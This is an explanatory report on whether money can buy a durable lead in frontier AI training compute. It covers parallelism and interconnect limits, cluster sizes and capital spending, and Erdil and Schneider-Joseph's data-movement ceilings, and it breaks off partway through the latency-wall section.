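# Can money buy a compute lead in frontier AI? Interconnect limits, cluster size and the durability of an advantage

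## How a training cluster works and why its chips must keep exchanging data

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Companies train these models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The main kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A training cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one training run, and some clusters hold more than 100,000 of them. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips at $3 million. At that price, 100,000 chips cost about $4.2 billion, before the building and its power supply.

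Developers need so many chips because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). At half the chip's peak rate, one TPU v5p would need about 870 years to do this, while 18,823 of them would need 17 days. A common training method keeps about ten bytes in memory per parameter, so a chip with 96 GB can hold at most about 9 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because intermediate results also take up memory.

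### One training step

A language model consists of layers, each made up mainly of large tables of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in a long series of steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides training on a single GPU into three parts.

In the forward pass, the chip takes a batch of text, cut into word-pieces called tokens, and runs it through the layers in order. The model predicts each next token, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the chip works through the layers in reverse and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. These values, one per weight, form the gradient. The weight update then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

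Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million takes about 940,000 steps.

The amount of arithmetic in training is easy to estimate. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass and twice as many operations in the backward pass, for a total of six FLOP per parameter per token. For Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

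### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Lockwood describes the resulting traffic in notes on the design of supercomputers for AI. The forward pass needs no communication because the copies are identical. In the backward pass, each copy computes a different gradient because it has processed different text. The cluster has to add the gradients together before any copy updates its weights, or the copies would drift apart.

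This addition is a collective operation, an exchange in which many chips combine or share data at once. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems*, define the four that matter most:

- An all-reduce adds up values from all chips and returns the total to every chip.
- A reduce-scatter adds up the values but leaves each chip with only one piece of the total.
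- An all-gather collects such pieces, so that every chip ends with the whole.
- An all-to-all sends a different piece from each chip to each of the others.

An all-reduce is the same as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. Developers use this to save memory. In sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the weights and uses an all-gather to fetch the rest of each layer's weights shortly before computing that layer.

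Tensor parallelism divides the tables inside each layer among several chips, so each chip calculates part of the layer. The chips must then exchange activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next, before the calculation can continue. Song and colleagues cite measurements on NVIDIA H100 chips in which collective operations took 22 to 47 per cent of the time of each training step for GPT-3 and Llama 2 models using tensor parallelism. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 17 to 43 per cent as the group grew from 8 chips to 32. How To Scale Your Model calculates that on TPU v5p chips, most models can use only 8 to 16 chips per tensor group before communication takes longer than arithmetic.

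Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers. Each group passes its activations only to the next group, so the traffic is small. The last group sits idle until the first batch reaches it, so developers split the batch into microbatches to keep more groups busy at once.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many subnetworks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few. Different chips hold different experts, so the cluster has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then return the results, with an all-to-all exchange in each direction. The routing depends on the text, so it changes from batch to batch. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) timed the sending half of this exchange with NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest chip-to-chip link, switched off. Sending took about 161 microseconds among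 8 GPUs and 219 to 225 microseconds among 64.

How well a link serves each method depends on its bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the delay before data arrives.

| Method | What the chips send | How often | What matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step, layer by layer during the backward pass | Bandwidth |
| Tensor | Activations within a layer | Several times per layer, in both passes | Both, since the chips wait for every exchange |
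| Pipeline | Activations between blocks of layers | Once per microbatch at each boundary, in both passes | Latency |
| Expert | Activations of individual tokens | Twice per expert layer, in both passes | Both; latency when messages are small |

Large runs combine these methods and match each to a part of the network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does it. Tensor traffic is mostly exposed, meaning that the chips stand idle while it travels, so Meta keeps it on the fastest links. Expert and pipeline traffic is partly exposed. Gradient traffic is large, but software can mostly hide it by sending it while the chips are computing, so it can cross the slower parts of the network. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that followed the same logic.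 The Swiss supercomputer Alps has four GPUs per server, so the team fixed the tensor groups at four chips and tuned the data and pipeline groups around that.

### The levels of the hardware

Data moves within and between clusters over four kinds of connection, each slower than the one before. The first connects a chip to its own memory. The scale-up network joins the chips of one server, rack or pod with very fast links. The scale-out network, which uses Ethernet or a similar standard called InfiniBand, joins racks or pods into a cluster. The scale-across network joins clusters in different buildings, cities or regions.

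The table gives bandwidth per chip for two 2026 systems. The figures for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, come from NVIDIA's specifications. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the memory figures for Google's TPU 8t, and ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives its network figures. Network engineers usually count in bits and chip designers in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a link of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

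| Level | NVIDIA Rubin | Google TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | 288 GB at 19.2 TB/s | 216 GB at 6.5 TB/s |
| Scale-up network | 3 TB/s (1.5 TB/s each way), among 72 chips | 2.4 TB/s, among 9,600 chips |
| Scale-out network | 0.45 TB/s (0.225 TB/s each way) | 0.05 TB/s |
| Scale-across network | Spectrum-XGS Ethernet, shared | Jupiter network, shared |

NVIDIA has lowered its bandwidth figures for Rubin since the announcement. The launch table in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* listed 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for the scale-up links. Within a site, bandwidth drops most at the edge of the scale-up network in both the Rubin and TPU 8t systems. A Rubin chip can send data almost seven times as fast to a chip in its own rack as to the rest of the cluster, and for the TPU 8t the ratio is above twenty. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) gives 900 GB/s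 and 50 GB/s for the two links on the older B200 chip, a ratio of eighteen.

NVIDIA and Google have designed their scale-up networks differently. NVIDIA's is small, but every pair of chips in it has the same latency and bandwidth, as *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) explains. Google's pod is more than a hundred times larger, and its chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the farthest chip in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid is 16 hops away (4 + 4 + 8). The grid works well for exchanges between neighbours, which dominate the training of dense models (those without experts), but less well for the all-to-all exchanges of expert models.

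Latency is harder to compare, because vendors tend to publish ratios. NVIDIA says its current scale-up links have a third of the latency of alternatives based on off-the-shelf Ethernet. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's network, compared with two chips in the same rack, latency is 7 times higher between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings. Gherghescu and colleagues assume that a signal takes 60 milliseconds to travel between the east and west coasts of the United States and back, several hundred times as long as the 161-microsecond expert exchange above.

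### The gradient traffic of a 70-billion-parameter model

For example, a dense model of 70 billion parameters might be trained on servers of eight chips, with each chip having its own 800 Gb/s link to the scale-out network. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a real cluster of NVIDIA B300 chips with this layout. In the example, each server holds one copy of the model, split across its eight chips by tensor parallelism. Each chip is then responsible for an eighth of the gradient, which is 17.5 GB at two bytes per weight.

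The servers add up their gradients with a ring all-reduce. The chips in the same position in each server form a logical circle, and each chip sends data only to the next. With N chips in the ring, the gradient travels in N pieces. For N − 1 rounds each chip receives a piece, adds its own numbers and passes the piece on, after which every piece is complete somewhere in the ring. Another N − 1 rounds carry the finished sums to everyone. Each chip therefore sends

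2 × (N − 1)/N × 17.5 GB ≈ 35 GB

and at 100 GB/s this takes 0.35 seconds. The time hardly changes with the number of servers, because each chip sends about twice its share of the gradient whether the ring has a hundred members or two thousand.

Suppose that each training step of a 70-billion-parameter model processes 16.8 million tokens and that each chip sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With 16,384 chips, each chip processes 1,024 tokens per step, which requires 6 × 70 billion × 1,024 = 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and takes 0.43 seconds. The backward pass takes two-thirds of that time. Plain data parallelism can overlap communication with computation only during this pass, because the gradients do not exist earlier and the weights cannot be updated until the gradients have been exchanged.

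| Chips | Arithmetic per step | Backward pass | Gradient exchange | Exposed part | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.86 s | 0.57 s | 0.35 s | none | 0.86 s |
| 16,384 | 0.43 s | 0.29 s | 0.35 s | 0.06 s | 0.49 s |
| 32,768 | 0.22 s | 0.14 s | 0.35 s | 0.21 s | 0.42 s |

With 8,192 chips, the cluster can exchange all the data while the chips are computing, so the exchange adds no time to training. With 16,384 chips, only about 82 per cent of the exchange overlaps with computation, and with 32,768 only about 41 per cent does. As a result, the first doubling makes training 74 per cent faster, but the second makes it only 17 per cent faster, even though it adds twice as many chips.

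Developers can improve on this simplified case. They can enlarge the batch so that each chip does more arithmetic per exchange, though beyond the critical batch size more data per step hardly reduces the number of steps needed. They can also spread each copy of the model over more chips so that each chip has less gradient to send, but this adds tensor or pipeline traffic. How To Scale Your Model estimates that on TPU v5p chips, sharded data parallelism alone needs about 850 tokens per chip to keep communication hidden behind computation, and that adding tensor parallelism reduces this to about 100.

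Latency also adds to the exchange time. A ring of 2,048 servers needs 4,094 rounds one after another, and a delay of ten microseconds in each would add 0.04 seconds. *FlexLink* (2025) reports the same effect inside a single server. A ring of eight GPUs needs 14 rounds, and diverting part of the traffic to slower links with higher latency no longer sped up the exchange. Communication libraries can shorten the sequence of rounds by arranging the exchange as a tree or as a hierarchy of smaller groups.

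The bandwidth a cluster needs also depends on the type of model. Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than dense models, because they reduce the arithmetic without reducing the gradient traffic. Gherghescu and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical model of 100 trillion parameters on 1.67 million GPUs with 800 Gb/s links. In the dense version, the backward pass through one layer takes about 265 milliseconds and the gradient exchange over the scale-out network takes about 147, so the exchange can overlap with the computation. In a mixture-of-experts version of similar total size, each token uses only two of eight experts, which cuts the backward pass to about 90 milliseconds. The cluster must still exchange the gradients of all the experts, which takes about 178 milliseconds, so the network becomes the bottleneck.

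### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which every chip must finish each step before any chip starts the next. The all-reduce enforces this because its sum is not complete until the last contribution arrives. The slowest chip or transfer therefore determines how long each step takes.

If one chip in a cluster of 100,000 takes 10 per cent longer to finish its share of every step, all the others wait for it unless there is slack elsewhere. The cluster then loses about 9 per cent of its output, equivalent to the work of about 9,000 chips.

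Occasional delays add up in a similar way, because the other chips must wait when any one stalls. If each chip has a probability p of stalling during a given step, the probability that at least one of N chips stalls is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in 100,000, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a delay in about 10 per cent of its steps, and a cluster of 100,000 equally reliable chips has one in about 63 per cent.

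Synchronised exchange also causes problems for the network. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes traffic that arrives in intense bursts lasting milliseconds, because the chips all start exchanging data at about the same moment. The bursts strain the switches' memory, and one slow machine can hold back the entire cluster. Lockwood notes that developers can use asynchronous methods, in which the copies of the model do not synchronise after every pass, but they then have to take extra care that the model still learns properly.

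### From chips owned to useful arithmetic

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own calculations. Communication that doesn't overlap with computation lowers it, as do idle pipeline stages and waits for memory. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training. At an MFU of 40 per cent, the value in Lockwood's example, it delivers about 396 trillion.

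A chip's peak depends on the number format, so MFU comparisons are fair only if the format is the same. NVIDIA lists a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a Rubin chip with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. A Rubin chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is at 50 per cent of its 16-bit peak but 11 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

Effective training time is the share of a run in which training advances, rather than being stopped or repeating lost work. Google calls a similar measure "goodput". In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat gives a design target of more than 97 per cent for the TPU 8t. In a 90-day run, each percentage point is about 22 hours.

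The useful arithmetic of a run is then a product:

useful FLOP = chips in the run × peak rate per chip × MFU × effective training time × duration in seconds

A hypothetical developer owns one million H100-equivalents, or the computing capacity of one million H100 chips. It has 300,000 of them at its largest site and uses 100,000 for one training run, while the rest serve customers or run experiments. With an MFU of 40 per cent and an effective training time of 90 per cent, a 90-day run performs about 2.8 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP. That is 3.6 per cent of what the whole fleet could do at peak in the same period.

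A rival that puts 150,000 of the same chips into its run, with an MFU of 30 per cent and an effective training time of 80 per cent, does the same amount of useful arithmetic as 100,000 chips with an MFU of 40 per cent and an effective training time of 90 per cent (150,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 100,000 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 36,000). It has spent 50 per cent more on chips for the run and gained no lead. The chips a company owns, the chips at one site, the chips in one run and the useful arithmetic done are therefore four different quantities, and a company can lead in one without leading in the next.

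### The question and four answers

There are four main positions on whether a developer with enough capital can turn it into a lead in usable compute, and whether such a lead lasts.

- **Money is enough:** capital buys the chips, the networks and the engineers, and known methods keep most of the hardware busy even in very large clusters.
- **Data movement sets a ceiling:** communication grows relative to arithmetic as chips are added, and because steps must follow one another and each has a minimum duration, there is a largest run that fits in a given time (the latency wall), whatever the budget.
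- **Operating skill is the scarce input:** many companies can order 100,000 chips, but few can keep them working on one calculation for months.
- **A purchased lead fades:** rivals can later buy better chips for less money, and improved training methods let them reach the same results with less compute.

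## The case that money is enough

Several people who build and pay for the largest clusters hold all or much of this view. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, opened the Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. On *Our gigafactory*, its web page about the project, xAI writes that "Progress in AI is driven by compute". It built the cluster in four months after others had said it would take 24. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, made the financial case to investors in October 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes him calling AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and adding, "We can fund this plan."

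The argument is that a developer can pay suppliers and engineers to remove obstacles to a larger cluster, such as too little electricity or a network with too few ports, as other developers have done before. The developer then uses the larger cluster to train a better model, and revenue from that model pays for a still larger cluster. Each round costs more than the last, so rivals with less capital eventually drop out.

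### Obstacles that gave way

In June 2024, electricity was a major obstacle to building a cluster of 100,000 chips, which needs about 150 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, wrote that no single data centre building had room for a new installation of that size, and that xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis for lack of other options. That factory became Colossus 1. Using satellite images, permits and company filings, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 2* that xAI's next site in Memphis had 239 MW for computing equipment in October 2025 and 946 MW in June 2026.

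xAI obtained much of this power by paying for its own supply. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe how it bought a former power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and turned to rental companies for gas turbines. State regulators let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. xAI's orders made up 67 per cent of the order book of one supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure. SpaceXAI is now building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring more chips online, as Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports.

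Construction times have also fallen. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that xAI took six months to bring Colossus 2 from nothing to 200 MW of cooling, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build the same capacity. This only partly supports the case that money is enough. A company with enough money can evidently build a very large site quickly, but xAI had almost no outside revenue at the time and its rivals had plenty of capital. Something else must explain the nine months xAI saved, such as its management or its readiness to use temporary turbines.

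Large networks have become cheaper to build and need fewer people to run. Engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA designed a network that joins more than 100,000 chips at full bandwidth, using two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches of a conventional design (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*). The engineers wanted very small teams to be able to manage the networks of several supercomputers, and they have published the specification for anyone to use. This makes it easier for a newcomer to buy what it needs, but it also makes a lead harder to buy because rivals can use the same design.

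Patel and Nishball do not share the view that money is enough. They wrote in 2024 that building clusters of this size is "a lot more complicated than just throwing money at the problem", and that keeping the chips busy is harder still. xAI later had trouble running Colossus 1 well.

### The largest sites since 2024

Epoch AI has found that the computing capacity of the largest AI site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain, and when Epoch varied its data at random within the margins of error, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

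| From | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
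| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

xAI built the first 100,000 chips of Colossus 1 in 122 days and says that it doubled the number in another 92. Company counts are not exact: xAI's page gives the number of H100s as 200,000 in one place and 180,000 in another. Ontiveros and colleagues counted about 200,000 H100s and H200s in September 2025, plus some 30,000 of the newer GB200s.

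The figures for Colossus 2 are in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is much lower. Epoch's estimate of 1,112,000 is based on about 440,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, so each counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. At the same ratio, the November estimate of 1,475,000 corresponds to about 580,000 chips. SpaceXAI adds chips in blocks of 110,000, according to the Russian technology news story *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026). Morales reports a plan to add 660,000 GPUs in 2026, which would bring the company's total close to 1.44 million. That total counts physical chips across the company, whereas Epoch's 1,475,000 measures the capacity of one site in H100-equivalents.

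### How large a single job has been

Epoch AI points out that the largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster, because a company may not use all of it as one cluster even if a network connects all its servers. It also counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are less than 10 km apart, and these buildings may not share a network. The three users of Colossus 2 are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

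The largest training jobs that developers have documented use far fewer GPUs than the largest sites contain. In 2024 Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Araujo and colleagues describe jobs at OpenAI that ran on the two-layer network mentioned above and used 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Meta has used up to 98,000 GPUs, but in tests of a method for continuing training when hardware fails.

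The 75,000 chips were GB200s, so the job had the peak capacity of about 190,000 H100s. That is about an eighth of Colossus 2's November 2026 capacity of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Using the raw chip count would give a twentieth and make the gap look more than twice as large as it is, because it counts GB200s against H100-equivalents.

In H100-equivalents, the OpenAI job was almost twelve times the size of the Llama 3 run. Over roughly the same period, the largest site grew almost fifteen-fold, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2. Documented jobs have therefore grown nearly as much as sites, which is good evidence that money is enough. However, these figures measure only peak capacity, not useful arithmetic.

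There are signs of larger jobs, but none amounts to a documented run. *MRC & MSCCL++*, a 2026 slide presentation on the OpenAI network, refers to "100K+ GPUs in a single synchronous training job", but the figure appears in a description of the problems such networks have to solve and is not tied to a particular model or date. xAI describes Colossus 1 as 200,000 GPUs "in a single interconnected cluster", but such a cluster can also run many separate jobs. OpenAI says it uses the network described in the slides at all its largest GB200 supercomputers, including those in Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites. Epoch's estimate for Abilene in May 2026 was about 510,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the 75,000-GPU job needed. Developers publish little about their current runs, so the largest may well have used more than 75,000 chips.

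Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculates that if training runs keep growing at their recent rate, the largest could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, about thirteen times the capacity of the 75,000-GPU job.

### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Fitzgerald has collected their forecasts, in billions of dollars:

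| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. These totals cover much more than training clusters. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, AWS, which also rents out ordinary computing.

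Whether better models pay for the next cluster is less clear. Amazon has a stronger case than Meta. It reports that customers who spend on AI also buy more of its other cloud services, and it believes AWS can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26 per cent, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its investments "are paying off". But operating income fell by 37 per cent because costs rose by 68 per cent. Gerut (2026) attributes the squeeze on profit to legal settlements as well as AI spending. Meta's new AI agent, Muse, is still expensive to run. The company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to earn a profit from it once its revenue has grown.

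Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running costs and capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the preceding twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, though a European Commission fine and stocks of TPU systems for sale contributed to Alphabet's. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Investors have become nervous. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a $1 trillion fall in the Nasdaq 100 partly to five technology companies' plans to spend up to $828 billion in 2026.

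Money has not run out so far, even for a company without a profitable business behind it. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI to raise the tens of billions of dollars it needed for Colossus 2 from new investors, possibly in the Middle East, or through Musk's other companies. By August 2026, Epoch put the capital cost of the site at $35.8 billion.

### What one cluster costs

Epoch estimates that the first phase of Colossus 2, which had about 110,000 GB200 chips, cost $9.1 billion. Two other figures allow a rough breakdown of that cost. Gherghescu and colleagues put the price of a 72-chip rack at $3 million, and in the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure outlay on servers and networking equipment and 35 per cent on data centres.

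| Part | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of chips, including their scale-up network | $4.6 billion | 50% |
| Scale-out network, storage and other equipment | $1.3 billion | 15% |
| Building, cooling and power supply | $3.2 billion | 35% |
| Total | $9.1 billion | 100% |

The network figure is the least certain, because it is what remains after subtracting the racks from Alphabet's 65 per cent. Alphabet also uses its own TPUs and builds differently from xAI.

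Network costs depend heavily on distance. In 2024, Patel and Nishball compared the prices of optical transceivers, which send data through glass fibre. Transceivers that reach up to about 2 km could cost 2.5 times as much as those that reach 50 metres, and longer-range ones could cost more than ten times as much. Copper cables are cheaper than any of these but reach less than 3 metres. Spreading a cluster over several buildings therefore raises the cost of connecting each chip.

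Electricity costs little by comparison. At the 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Patel and Nishball used, running 239 MW of computing equipment for a year costs about $163 million before cooling, or less than 2 per cent of the $9.1 billion. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, whose servers alone cost over $4 billion, they calculated an annual electricity bill of $123.9 million. A developer could pay twice the usual price for power with little effect on the total, which helps to explain why xAI was willing to rent turbines.

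### What the argument has to assume

The argument assumes that money will keep overcoming limits. The limits it has overcome so far were shortages of buildings, power and network equipment, all of which suppliers sell. Money may do much less to reduce the time a signal needs to cross a cluster, or the number of training steps that must run in sequence.

Supply also has to respond to price. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, only 3 per cent of its budget, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Jin reports that the main constraint on expanding Colossus 2 is now optical links and network equipment. In June 2026 Epoch's researchers predicted that, despite record spending, no site would have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

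The most doubtful assumption is that rivals cannot match the spending. Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026, which is about a sixth of Amazon's budget for the year and a quarter of Meta's. The four companies' combined budgets would pay for about twenty such sites. By Epoch's estimates, the record for the largest site changed hands seven times between June 2025 and June 2026. Some of those changes fall within the margin of error, but no owner was far ahead for long. A company that slightly outspends its rivals can expect them to catch up within months.

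The assumption holds better for smaller developers, since few of them can raise tens of billions of dollars for one site. But they can still rent computing capacity, as Anthropic does at New Carlisle, which Amazon owns, and at both Colossus sites, which belong to a competitor.

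## The case that data movement sets a ceiling on a single run

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a training run can get when chips have to exchange data and training steps have to run one after another. Ege Erdil was then a researcher at Epoch AI, and David Schneider-Joseph was an outside collaborator.

"Data movement limits to frontier model training" finds two limits for a three-month run. Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, the chips spend much more of their time waiting for data, so MFU falls and each extra dollar buys less training compute. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips can finish the run in time, so spending more doesn't help.

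### What the model assumes

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a language model as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by two large tables of weights. The simple version of their calculation assumes the following:

- The run lasts three months.
- The developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that this ratio gives the best model for a given amount of compute, and researchers call it the Chinchilla rule. A model with P parameters then needs 6 × P × 20P = 120P² FLOP.
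- Each step processes 4 million tokens, and the model has 100 layers.
- The chips sit in servers of eight joined by NVLink, and a slower InfiniBand network connects the servers.
- No chip ever fails, and every expert receives an equal share of the tokens.

Real chips fail and real experts get uneven loads, so an actual cluster may lose efficiency at a smaller size than the model predicts.

The two researchers also wrote a detailed simulation in which the batch size and the number of layers grow with the model. For each size of run, it tries every combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism to find the smallest cluster that finishes in time.

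### Why traffic grows relative to arithmetic

Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 100 times as much compute has ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. If the batch size stays the same, it also has ten times as many steps. To finish in the same time, the run must complete each step in a tenth of the time, even though each step requires ten times as much arithmetic. This takes 100 times as many chips, but the weight matrices they share are only ten times larger, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

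Smaller pieces of work need more communication for each unit of arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how many numbers the whole cluster sends in one training step under each method:

| Method | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|
| Data | 2 × P × (n − 1) |
| Tensor | about 8 × b × L × √(d₁ × d₂ × n) |
| Pipeline | 2 × b × d₁ × (n − 1) |
| Expert | 2 × b × d₁ × (L − 1) × (n − 1)/n |

Here n is the number of parts the method splits the work into, P is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens in a batch, and L is the number of layers. Each weight table has dimensions d₁ and d₂.

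Adding chips increases the total data sent between them in each training step but doesn't change the total arithmetic. For a dense model, the developer keeps this traffic lowest by increasing data, tensor and pipeline parallelism together. Total traffic then grows with the fourth root of the number of chips, so a cluster with 16 times as many chips sends twice as much data in each step. Each chip does a sixteenth of the arithmetic but sends an eighth of the data. Its links are no faster, so communication takes twice as long relative to arithmetic.

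Data movement can also limit speed inside each chip. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP and about 3d² reads and writes to memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the memory traffic only to a quarter. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck when d is below about 900.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

There is a shortest time, τ, in which a server can complete one matrix multiplication without its memory or network holding it up. A cluster that divides the work more finely than this leaves its chips waiting. For a dense model, the formula for the largest efficient run comes down to

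largest run ≈ (1/480) × (b/L × t/τ)² FLOP

where t is the length of the run in seconds. The hardware specifications in the paper give a τ of about 104 microseconds for a server of eight H100s. With 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 90 days, the result is about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would occupy about 2.4 million H100s running close to their peak rate.

An older server of eight A100s has a τ of about 89 microseconds, so its limit is slightly higher, at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 server does 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second, but its network is only twice as fast and its memory 2.2 times as fast. To be fully used, it needs pieces of work 3.7 times as large, which take longer to complete than the A100 server's smaller pieces. The H100 is still the better chip for any run below the limit, since fewer of them can do the same work.

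The full simulation gives the same values for dense models, and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models on H100s. The limit is the point where MFU drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain, and larger runs lose even more.

Epoch AI's companion article, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives the two limits as 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The body of the paper gives the same figures, and the abstract rounds them to the nearest power of ten. The rounding matters little because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph claim accuracy only to within one or two powers of ten. The limit scales with the square of the batch size, so tripling the batch size raises it ninefold.

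More chips still help beyond the first limit. As long as bandwidth is the bottleneck, they expect utilisation to fall in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A cluster with eight times as many chips would then do four to five times as much useful arithmetic. A rich developer could still buy a larger run than its rivals, but it would pay up to twice as much for each useful FLOP as it would on the smaller cluster.

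### The latency wall

The second limit comes from the number of steps in a run, which depends on how much data each step can usefully process. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, because it averages over more text. At some point the gradient is accurate enough and extra text adds little. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B/b)

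Here b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size. A step with a batch of size B makes half the progress of a step with an infinitely large batch. A batch four times as large makes 80 per cent, so four times the arithmetic yields 1.6 times the progress. Far below B, doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps. A developer who wants to finish quickly without wasting compute therefore uses a batch near B, and the number of steps is then the total number of tokens divided by B.

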